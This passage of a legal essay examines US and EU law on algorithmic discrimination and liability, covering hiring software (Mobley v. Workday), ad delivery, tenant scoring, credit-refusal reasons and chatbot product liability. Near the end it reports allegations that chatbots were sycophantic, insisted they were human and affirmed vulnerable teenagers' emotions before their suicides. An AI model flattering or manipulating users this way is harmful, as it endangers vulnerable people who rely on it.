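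Choosing a model for its effect on racial groups may itself be unlawful. In *Ricci v DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well. The 1991 act also forbids adjusting test scores by race. A developer who compares models before anyone applies is easier to defend than New Haven, because the developer takes no results away and scores every applicant the same way. The larger obstacle is practical, since only the company that trained the model can easily make the comparison, and the 1991 act requires the applicant to prove that an alternative exists.

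### Mobley and the software company

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that from 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs through sites that use software from Workday, a large supplier of human resources systems, and that every application failed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) recounts one application submitted at 12:55 a.m. and rejected at 1:50 a.m. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

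Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers. Workday argued that it only sells software and that the statutes cover employers and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show how Workday fell within the statutes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* He amended the complaint, and the EEOC filed a brief supporting him.

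In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims in *Mobley v. Workday* proceed under Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. All three statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. Appeals courts had held since the 1980s that an outside company is an agent if an employer hands over one of its traditional functions, such as hiring. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools rejected some candidates and recommended others. Nothing in the statutes distinguishes a human agent from an automated one, and Lin wrote that drawing that distinction "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

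In Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin limited her ruling that a software vendor can be an employer's agent to software that takes part in the hiring decision. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the company that makes the spreadsheet software is not the employer's agent. She also held that Workday was not an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because they require more than a company's knowledge that its tool disadvantages a group.

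Judge Lin kept the accepted meaning of "agent", which already covered outside companies, and applied it to a kind of company that Congress had not pictured. Workday disputed that meaning, arguing that the word only makes employers liable for what their agents do, and that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had ruled out suits against agents in 1993. Judge Lin replied that the 1993 case concerned individual supervisors, not outside companies.

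One of the judge's arguments fits the surviving disparate-impact claims less well. She had asked Workday about a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer would not know, so unless the vendor is liable, nobody is. That gap exists only for intentional discrimination, and she dismissed that claim. In a disparate-impact case, the employer is liable for the tool's effects whether or not it understands them. The better reason for letting applicants sue the vendor is that each employer sees only a fraction of the applications, which may be too few to show a pattern, while the vendor has the model and all the results.

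Judge Lin did not have to stretch the statute's wording as far as the Court of Justice did in *SCHUFA*, where it widened the meaning of "decision" to reach the credit agency. In her view, Congress had anticipated the problem by including "agent" in the definition of "employer".

### The collective and the rulings of 2026

In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, which other applicants may choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations", according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Workday objected that its customers use the tools differently, but she answered that the central issue, whether the system disadvantages people over 40, can be decided on evidence common to the group. According to Bloomberg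 Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Workday can try to show, after the parties have exchanged evidence, that the members' situations differ too much for a collective action. The group could be very large, because Workday told the court that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its software in that period. In July 2025 Judge Lin added applicants screened by HiredScore, an AI product Workday had bought, and in December she approved a plan for notifying people.

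The age claim has a weakness unrelated to software. Title VII's disparate-impact provision protects "employees or applicants for employment", but the corresponding sentence in the ADEA mentions only employees. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have therefore held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims about age. Workday made this argument in January 2026. It added that a 2017 decision from the same California court, which favoured applicants, was no longer valid after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court ruling that ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

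Judge Lin rejected both arguments on 6 March 2026. HR Dive reports that she found *Loper Bright* did not apply. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers the ruling unremarkable and notes that *Loper Bright* lets courts agree with an agency without requiring them to. Bussing is right about *Loper Bright*, but two appeals courts have taken the opposite view from Judge Lin, and whether older applicants can bring disparate-impact claims could well decide the case. In early July Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal that question to the Ninth Circuit before trial, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If the Ninth Circuit sides with Workday on it, older applicants there will lose their federal disparate-impact claim, whether a person or a model rejected them.

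Two other 2026 rulings concern problems specific to machine learning. In March, Judge Lin dismissed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has cancer and asthma, because the complaint did not explain how screening software could have detected either condition. Hughes then alleged that such tools can infer illness from medical leave or from career patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. The judge let the revised claim proceed on 22 June, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Hughes still has to prove that Workday's tools make such inferences.

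The ruling on evidence may hurt the plaintiffs more. Law360 reported on 1 June that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protects it. This matters for the reply to Barocas and Selbst, because a company that tests its models under its lawyers' direction can learn which versions are less discriminatory and keep the results from plaintiffs, who need them for the third step. Plaintiffs can have their own experts test the tools, but this costs more and depends on how much access the court allows.

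The June order also allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Judge Lin struck a new claim by an Asian American plaintiff and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff because she had not given permission to add either. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and the court has not yet decided whether they do.

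### Federal enforcement recedes

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. That June the EEOC moved to drop its lawsuit against the convenience store chain Sheetz over criminal background checks. In September it gave its offices until the end of the month to close any charge based only on disparate impact, according to an internal memo seen by the Associated Press. People whose charges it closed could still sue on their own.

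On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they impose liability for effects alone and so push employers towards decisions based on race. According to Knappenberger's Courthouse News report, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026), the office would presume that selection procedures are job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible link to the job could create liability.

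For machine learning, this would make Barocas and Selbst's worry almost certain to come true. Any model trained to predict something connected with work has a plausible link to the job, so almost no hiring model could fail the second step. Duke Power might have passed too, since a company can plausibly say that it prefers employees with diplomas.

The office's constitutional concern has some basis. An employer that sees a ratio of 0.75 could be tempted to hire by race to raise it, and Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci* that disparate-impact law could conflict with equal protection. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* describes a response from former EEOC leaders, who point out that no other justice joined his opinion. They argue that the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated Title VII's bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible. The 1991 act also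 discourages quotas, since its third step gives employers a reason to find a better test. The office's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts.

NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July. According to the law firm Ogletree, the EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines, and its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). Colvin's (2026) *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* reports that the commission also voted that month to withdraw its 2012 guidance on criminal records.

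In July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending a 60-year-old requirement that large employers report the race and sex of their workforce each year. It considers the reports too burdensome for employers that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. If the reports end, investigators and researchers would lose the main federal record that could show a change in who gets hired as automated screening spreads.

Congress has not changed the 1991 act, so private plaintiffs can still sue under the provision even though the federal government does not enforce it. *Daily Report*'s *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their hiring, because liability will outlast the guidelines. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC when it published its guidance on AI, argues that the provision's central question,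 whether a screening device measures what the job requires, applies to résumé-scoring software as well as it does to a written test.

Private suits only partly replace EEOC enforcement. Rejected applicants seldom know what software an employer used or how other applicants fared, whereas the EEOC could investigate without first proving its case. Private suits also depend heavily on the plaintiffs' lawyers. In January 2026 Judge Lin questioned whether Mobley's lawyers could represent a class, saying the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel".

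### Laws written for hiring software

New York City took a technology-specific approach. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers "automated employment decision tools". An employer that uses one must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule uses, but only for race and sex, and the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish the 0.75 from the example and keep using the model. The audit would not cover Mobley's claims about age and disability.

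The city's rules also narrowed the law to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to override other conclusions. Employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool meets this test. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers that decide their tools are not covered also publish nothing. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

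New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors to compare groups defined by the categories in the EEOC's workforce reports. If the EEOC abolishes the reports, the law's definition will refer to a federal requirement that no longer exists, and the city may have to amend it.

Colorado's broader AI act, passed in May 2024, would have required developers and users of AI in important decisions, including hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a lighter disclosure law before the duty of reasonable care took effect.

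Illinois and California instead adapted their general discrimination laws. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has expressly prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, so the state's ban does not depend on how federal agencies interpret Title VII. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, define an employer's agent to include a company that performs hiring functions through an automated system, which nearly codifies the July 2024 ruling. Because the California claims remain in the case, Mobley's fellow plaintiffs can pursue claims that do not depend on whether the ADEA's disparate-impact provision, which omits the word "applicants", covers them.

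## US fair housing and fair lending law: ad delivery and credit models

Two other US statutes ban discrimination in housing and lending without naming any technology. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers the sale, rental and advertising of homes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) covers loans and requires lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down.

### How Facebook chooses who sees an ad

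The Fair Housing Act prohibits publishing a housing advertisement that "indicates any preference, limitation, or discrimination" based on race, sex or another protected characteristic. In 1968 that meant notices worded to keep some readers away. Facebook can show a neutrally worded listing mainly to people of one race, and this provision is hard to apply to such cases. The act also makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home because of the same characteristics. In 2015 the Supreme Court read that phrase as referring to effects, and held that plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under the act.

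Advertisers on Facebook choose the audience for their ads, and early complaints concerned that choice. In 2016 ProPublica reporters bought housing ads that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". In 2019 Facebook settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers of homes, jobs and credit from targeting users by age, gender or ZIP code.

Facebook then decides which members of the audience see the ad. Whenever a space opens on someone's screen, it holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an ad's total value as the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a score for the ad's quality.

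Suppose a landlord bids $10 per click, and Facebook's model estimates that one user has a 2 per cent chance of clicking and another has a 1 per cent chance. Leaving quality aside, the listing is worth 20 cents in the auction for the first user and 10 cents in the auction for the second. If the best rival ad is worth 15 cents in both, only the first user sees the listing. If the model's estimates differ on average between Black and white users, the listing will reach the two groups at different rates, even though the landlord never mentioned race.

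### The experiments of 2019

In March 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with "encouraging, enabling, and causing" violations of the Fair Housing Act. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) published such evidence the following month in *Discrimination through optimization*. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads, keeping the audience and bidding strategy the same while changing the ad.

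Facebook told advertisers the sex of the people who saw an ad but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which list race. They uploaded an audience with equal numbers of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so a viewer's location indicated their race. They also ran each housing ad on a second audience with the locations reversed, because people in one city might prefer a certain kind of home. About a tenth of the views came from outside the chosen areas, and they could not classify those.

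They then ran ads for eleven kinds of job for 24 hours, each with five different photographs. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was more than 90 per cent male and more than 70 per cent white. The ads for janitor jobs reached an audience that was more than 65 per cent female and more than 75 per cent Black. Audiences for the housing ads varied less. White users made up 27 per cent of the audience for ads for luxury rentals and 49 per cent for ads for cheap houses to buy.

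The evidence that Facebook skewed delivery is the difference in racial makeup between the audiences of ads that ran at the same time, targeted the same people and had the same budget. Competition from other advertisers cannot explain that difference, since all the ads faced the same competitors. An audience that is 27 per cent white does not by itself show skewed delivery, because Black and white voters in the sample may use the site at different rates. A control ad that linked to Google reached an audience with a similar racial makeup.

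Competition did affect who saw the ad when the researchers changed the budget. The same ad reached an audience that was over 55 per cent male on the smallest budgets and under 45 per cent male on the largest, apparently because women are more expensive to reach. A landlord with a small ad budget could therefore miss many women without intending to.

The researchers tested whether users had caused the skew by clicking on some ads more than others, as Facebook might have argued. They made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. In a test aimed at all US users, the masculine pictures still reached an audience that was about 60 per cent male, against about 45 per cent for the feminine ones. No human could have reacted to the images, so software almost certainly classified them.

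Ali and colleagues could not determine which features of an ad caused the skew or how housing ads in general were delivered, and they did not call the skew illegal. A platform could argue that it predicts clicks accurately and that people's interests differ, which resembles the defence that Barocas and Selbst feared employers would use for hiring models. The argument is weaker for housing ads because Facebook users have no practical way to find listings the platform doesn't show them, whereas a reader can pick up a newspaper aimed at other people.

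### The settlement with Meta

Facebook chose to have the charge heard in federal court, so HUD passed the case to the Justice Department, according to RTTNews' *Meta, US Dept. Of Justice Reach Settlement Over Discriminating Housing Ads*. On 21 June 2022 the department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and announced a settlement the same day. The department's complaint covered the delivery algorithm as well as the targeting tools, according to its announcement. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed, Reuters (2022) reported.

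The penalty was trivial for Meta, but the company also agreed to give up a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers and to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Because the parties settled, no court decided whether skewed delivery violates the Fair Housing Act, or whether Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for other people's content, would have shielded Meta. Ali and colleagues thought their results would make it harder for a platform to present itself as a neutral publisher.

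The system compares two sets of shares. One is each group's share of all the ads that eligible users saw over the previous 30 days. The other is its share of the views of the particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

| Group | Share of all ads seen by eligible users | Share of this ad's views | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 62% | 12 |
| Black | 20% | 12% | 8 |
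| Hispanic | 20% | 16% | 4 |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 |

In this invented case the differences add up to 24 percentage points, and the variance is half that, or 12 per cent. Facebook would have to move at least 12 per cent of the ad's views from white users to Black and Hispanic users to match the eligible audience.

While an ad runs, the system repeatedly measures its variance and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to reduce that variance. In the landlord's auctions, multiplying the bid by 1.6 for the user with a 1 per cent chance of clicking would raise the listing's value from 10 cents to 16, enough to beat the rival ad. Meta calculates the variance for the whole audience, taking sex from users' profiles and estimating race from surnames and ZIP codes. The part of the system that adjusts bids does not receive any individual's race or sex.

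In January 2023 the parties agreed on numerical targets. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the variance had to stay at or below 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of ads when measured by sex, and for 81 per cent when measured by race. The Fair Housing Act contains no such figures. The settlement in effect turned a general standard into a rule for one company, with far more technical detail than Congress could have written in 1968.

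### What the auditors found

Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, checked Meta's compliance. It recalculated the variances from summary figures that Meta supplied every four months. It did not run test ads, had no access to Meta's internal data and received no information about costs, so it could check Meta's calculations more easily than the underlying data.

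Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system by buying pairs of identical ads, with the system acting on only one of each pair. It reduced variance, but the ads it acted on reached fewer people for the same money, so advertisers paid for the remedy and fewer users saw the opportunities. The researchers also tried a different way of splitting an advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. Fairness therefore did not require the extra cost, which came from Meta's design.

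They had three complaints about the settlement's terms:

- The targets count views, not people, so a platform can improve its figures by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few Black users.
- An ad with 1,000 views counts as much as one with a million. A platform could meet the targets by adjusting only small advertisers' ads.
- A platform can reduce the variance by showing an ad to fewer white users without showing it to anyone else.

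The terms permit these things, but the study does not establish that Meta deliberately exploited all of them. They show how a company can meet a precise target without much benefit to the people the law protects. But the Justice Department probably could not have obtained any target by relying on the law's general words alone.

According to the Justice Department, court oversight under the agreement lasted only until 27 June 2026. From then on, the settlement no longer required Meta to run the system or submit to outside review, though the Fair Housing Act still applied to its ads. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads and could stop using it for them at any time.

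The government has also backed away from disparate impact, the legal theory behind the case. In January 2026, following the president's April 2025 order against disparate-impact enforcement, HUD proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act and leaving the courts to interpret the act. The rule was still a proposal in August, when HUD (2026) reopened the comment period to add changes to its rules for recipients of federal funds. The Supreme Court has already recognised disparate-impact claims, as NLIHC, a housing advocacy group, points out, so HUD cannot abolish them by changing its regulations. But HUD can stop bringing them, which matters a good deal in advertising because people rarely sue over a listing they never saw.

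### Scores for tenants

In *Louis v SafeRent*, Mary Louis, a Black woman, sued a company whose tenant-screening score had led a landlord to turn her down in 2021. She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of a tenant's rent. She and her fellow plaintiffs alleged that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage because it ignored vouchers and counted debts unrelated to rent.

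SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, much as SCHUFA had argued about banks and Workday about employers, but in July 2023 a federal judge in Massachusetts let the Fair Housing Act claims proceed. SafeRent then settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and the court approved the deal in November 2024. For five years the company must stop issuing the score for applicants with vouchers, and a third party must validate any replacement. Here too, the case ended without a ruling on whether the software discriminated.

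### Reasons for refusing a loan

Congress added the duty to give reasons to ECOA in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the reasons to be specific, so a lender cannot simply say that an applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually scored. A lender must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. Machine learning models often rely on such factors, but the commentary was written with scorecards in mind, which award points for each answer and add them up.

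ECOA requires the lender that refuses a loan to explain why, and passing on the main factors behind a credit agency's score is not enough. An American bank therefore could not have left an applicant in the position of the woman refused credit in the SCHUFA case. However, the required explanation is less detailed than the European one. A notice may say "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had moved too recently.

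The commentary accepts two ways of choosing reasons from a scorecard. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who narrowly passed, or with the average for all applicants. In the following invented example, the pass mark is 180 and the applicant scores 160.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
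|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 62 | 2 | 90 | 30 |
| Amount owed | 30 | 50 | 20 | 48 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 28 | 3 | 40 | 15 |
| Recent credit applications | 45 | 42 | None | 42 | None |
| Total | 160 | 182 | 22 | 220 | 60 |

Her main problem is the amount she owes when she is compared with applicants who just passed, but her payment history when she is compared with all applicants. The commentary allows either comparison. The choice affects her because she could pay off some debt within months, whereas a record of late payments takes years to improve.

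Machine learning adds another difficulty because a model need not award separate points for each factor. Suppose a model deducts 40 points only if an applicant has both large debts and a new job, and deducts 30 for a short credit history. For an applicant with all three, changing either the debts or the job alone raises the score by 40 points, while changing the credit history raises it by 30. Shapley values, a widely used method from game theory, average each factor's effect over every order in which one could add the factors. They attribute 20 points each to the debts and the job, which makes the credit history the largest cause at 30. The commentary permits other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but that test is hard to apply to a model without a points table.

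### The bureau's circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's duty to give reasons for refusing credit without needing new wording for complex models. In a 2022 circular, it told lenders that the Act's requirements apply in full whatever technology they use, and that failing to understand their own model does not excuse a vague notice. A lender that cannot identify the reasons for a refusal therefore cannot lawfully use the model to refuse credit.

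The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2023 circular dealt with the sample forms attached to Regulation B, which contain a checklist of common reasons for adverse credit decisions. Lenders had been ticking the closest reason on the list, and the bureau said this was unlawful if it was not the real reason. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

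On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the circulars on complex algorithms (PYMNTS, *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*) and sample forms (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). The withdrawal was "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center, which supports borrowers' lawyers, observes in its *Consumer Financial Protection Act* that the bureau did not dispute the documents' content or conclusions but generally no longer wanted to issue guidance.

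Lenders' obligations changed little, because the circulars had only explained a duty that remains in the statute, the regulation and the commentary. That duty to give reasons applied to machine learning as written, but the ban on discrimination needed outside researchers, a federal lawsuit and a custom-built system before it had much effect on ad delivery. Much of the difference comes from the evidence available. Someone who is refused a loan receives a notice, which a court can compare with the lender's records. Discrimination by a model usually shows up only in data about many people, which the company holds.

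An applicant whose adverse action notice lists "amount owed" as a reason learns nothing from it about how the model treats Black borrowers as a group, and someone who never saw an ad for the loan receives no notice.

### Lending rules without disparate impact

Regulation B had long recognised disparate impact as the "effects test". On 13 November 2025 the bureau proposed to remove it, and the final rule of April 2026 adopted the proposal largely as written, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). It does not change the duty to give reasons.

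The legal dispute is about the wording of ECOA, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The bureau concluded that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). ECOA also has no equivalent of "otherwise make unavailable", the phrase that helped persuade the Supreme Court in the housing case. Supporters of the old rule point out that congressional committees endorsed an effects test when they expanded the act in 1976, and that regulators adopted it soon afterwards. Even after *Loper Bright*, courts give more weight to agency interpretations that date from about the time of the statute and have remained consistent, which helps the old rule.

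The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May 2026. One of them, SolasAI, sells software that helps companies find less discriminatory models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, and that the parties will be filing arguments until 12 January 2027. It predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority may well side with the bureau. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit in October.

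Even a victory for the plaintiffs might not revive federal enforcement soon. The FTC, which also enforces ECOA against some lenders, has stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). But in September, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing and lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

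New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued in federal court to strike it down. The association says the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). As with hiring software, this objection is much weaker when a lender only chooses between equally accurate models before anyone applies.

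## Product liability law in the United States and the European Union

Product liability law lets a person injured by a product claim compensation from the manufacturer. Liability is strict, which means the claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the harm but need not prove that anyone was careless. In the United States, product liability is mostly judge-made state law, so courts can revise it. In the European Union, a 1985 directive sets the rules, and a new directive replaces it for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

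### Three kinds of defect

In 1963 the California Supreme Court held the maker of a home power tool strictly liable after a piece of wood flew out of it and struck the user's head. Other states followed, helped by the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law, called restatements, carry great weight with judges. American courts distinguish three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands.
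- A design defect makes every unit unreasonably dangerous, although each one is exactly as the maker intended.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk they would not expect.

Claimants who sue over a chatbot's dangerous answer usually allege defects of design and warning, because users of the same version share one model and the answer results from how the developer built it. The answer may still resemble a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle, because most of the chatbot's answers are harmless.

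Courts use two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Some ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh its risks against its usefulness, often by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. To illustrate the second test, suppose a chatbot answers 10 million questions about medicines a year, and one answer in 100,000 leads to an injury costing $50,000 on average, for a total of 100 injuries and $5 million of harm. If a $1 million safeguard would prevent 80 of those injuries, and so $4 million of harm, a court could well find the design defective without it.

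Each claimant must still prove causation. With that safeguard, each would have had an 80 per cent chance of escaping injury, which is enough where the law requires proof that something is more likely than not. If the safeguard prevented only 40 of the 100 injuries, it would still be worth its cost, but each claimant would have only a 40 per cent chance of having benefited from it, so a developer could win every case despite a defective design.

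### Why software stayed outside

The 1998 restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property", though it allows courts to include other things that people buy and use in a similar way, such as electricity. Software on its own does not obviously qualify, and courts have usually treated it as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

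Another obstacle is *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a case brought by two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, because product liability law concerns physical objects and not the ideas in a book. The court feared that a different rule would discourage publishing. It accepted that earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but compared such charts to a compass and the mushroom book to a book about how to use one. It added that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

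The EU's 1985 directive covers "all movables" and electricity. In 1988 the European Commission told a member of the European Parliament that this included software, but the Court of Justice never settled the question. In 2021 the Court ruled on inaccurate health advice in the Austrian newspaper *Kronen Zeitung*. A column on herbal remedies had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed it suffered a toxic reaction. The Court held that the advice was a service and did not make the printed newspaper a defective product.

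American and European judges thus excluded information from product liability for similar reasons. A chatbot combines features of a product with information, which these judges had kept apart, because people use the software like a tool and its output is information.

### *Garcia v Character Technologies*

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, started using it in April 2023, when the company still rated it suitable for 12-year-olds. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became dependent on a chatbot imitating a character from *Game of Thrones*, that he withdrew from his family and that his mental health declined. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the chatbot. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

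Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss on 21 May 2025 (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025). At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict liability does not apply to software because it is not a tangible good. Conway disagreed and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

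Conway reinterpreted "product" to cover more than physical goods, but only for part of what the app does. Judges had already taken a similar approach to social media, examining features such as age checks and notifications one by one. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes *Garcia* as extending that approach to generative AI.

Design is easier to separate from content for some features than for others. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design. Garcia also objected to chatbots that stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and insisted they were real people. These are also design choices, but they reach the user only as words. In a language model, the same parameters produce both the manner and the content of a reply, so a developer who changes one risks changing the other.

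Conway also let the claims against Google continue. Google had neither made nor distributed the app, but a company that supplies a defective component can be liable for the finished product. Garcia alleged that Google engineers had built the underlying model before leaving to found Character Technologies, and that Google later supplied specialised chips and cloud services that the app needed to run. Conway distinguished these services from a social network that anybody can join, because Google had tailored them to one customer. Strict liability thus helps when developers and suppliers blame each other, since the claimant may sue several of them at once.

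The allegation that Google knew of the defect was weaker. Garcia relied on concerns that Google employees had raised about an earlier chatbot. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the judge could not consider at that stage what Google had done since 2021 to correct the problems.

In July 2025 the court refused to let the defendants appeal before trial, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all of them. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits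 over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges may follow but need not.

### Raine and the coordinated suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, arguing that the chatbot was a defective product under the consumer-expectation test. In November OpenAI answered that he had misused the service and broken its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

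Two campaigning law firms filed seven more suits that month. They alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The firms asked for a single judge to manage the cases. Their petition listed the alleged defects as a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to affirm the user's emotions, and prompts that prolonged conversations. Hardly any of these concern the accuracy of an answer, so the list suits a legal rule that makes developers strictly liable for an app's design but not for the ideas it expresses.

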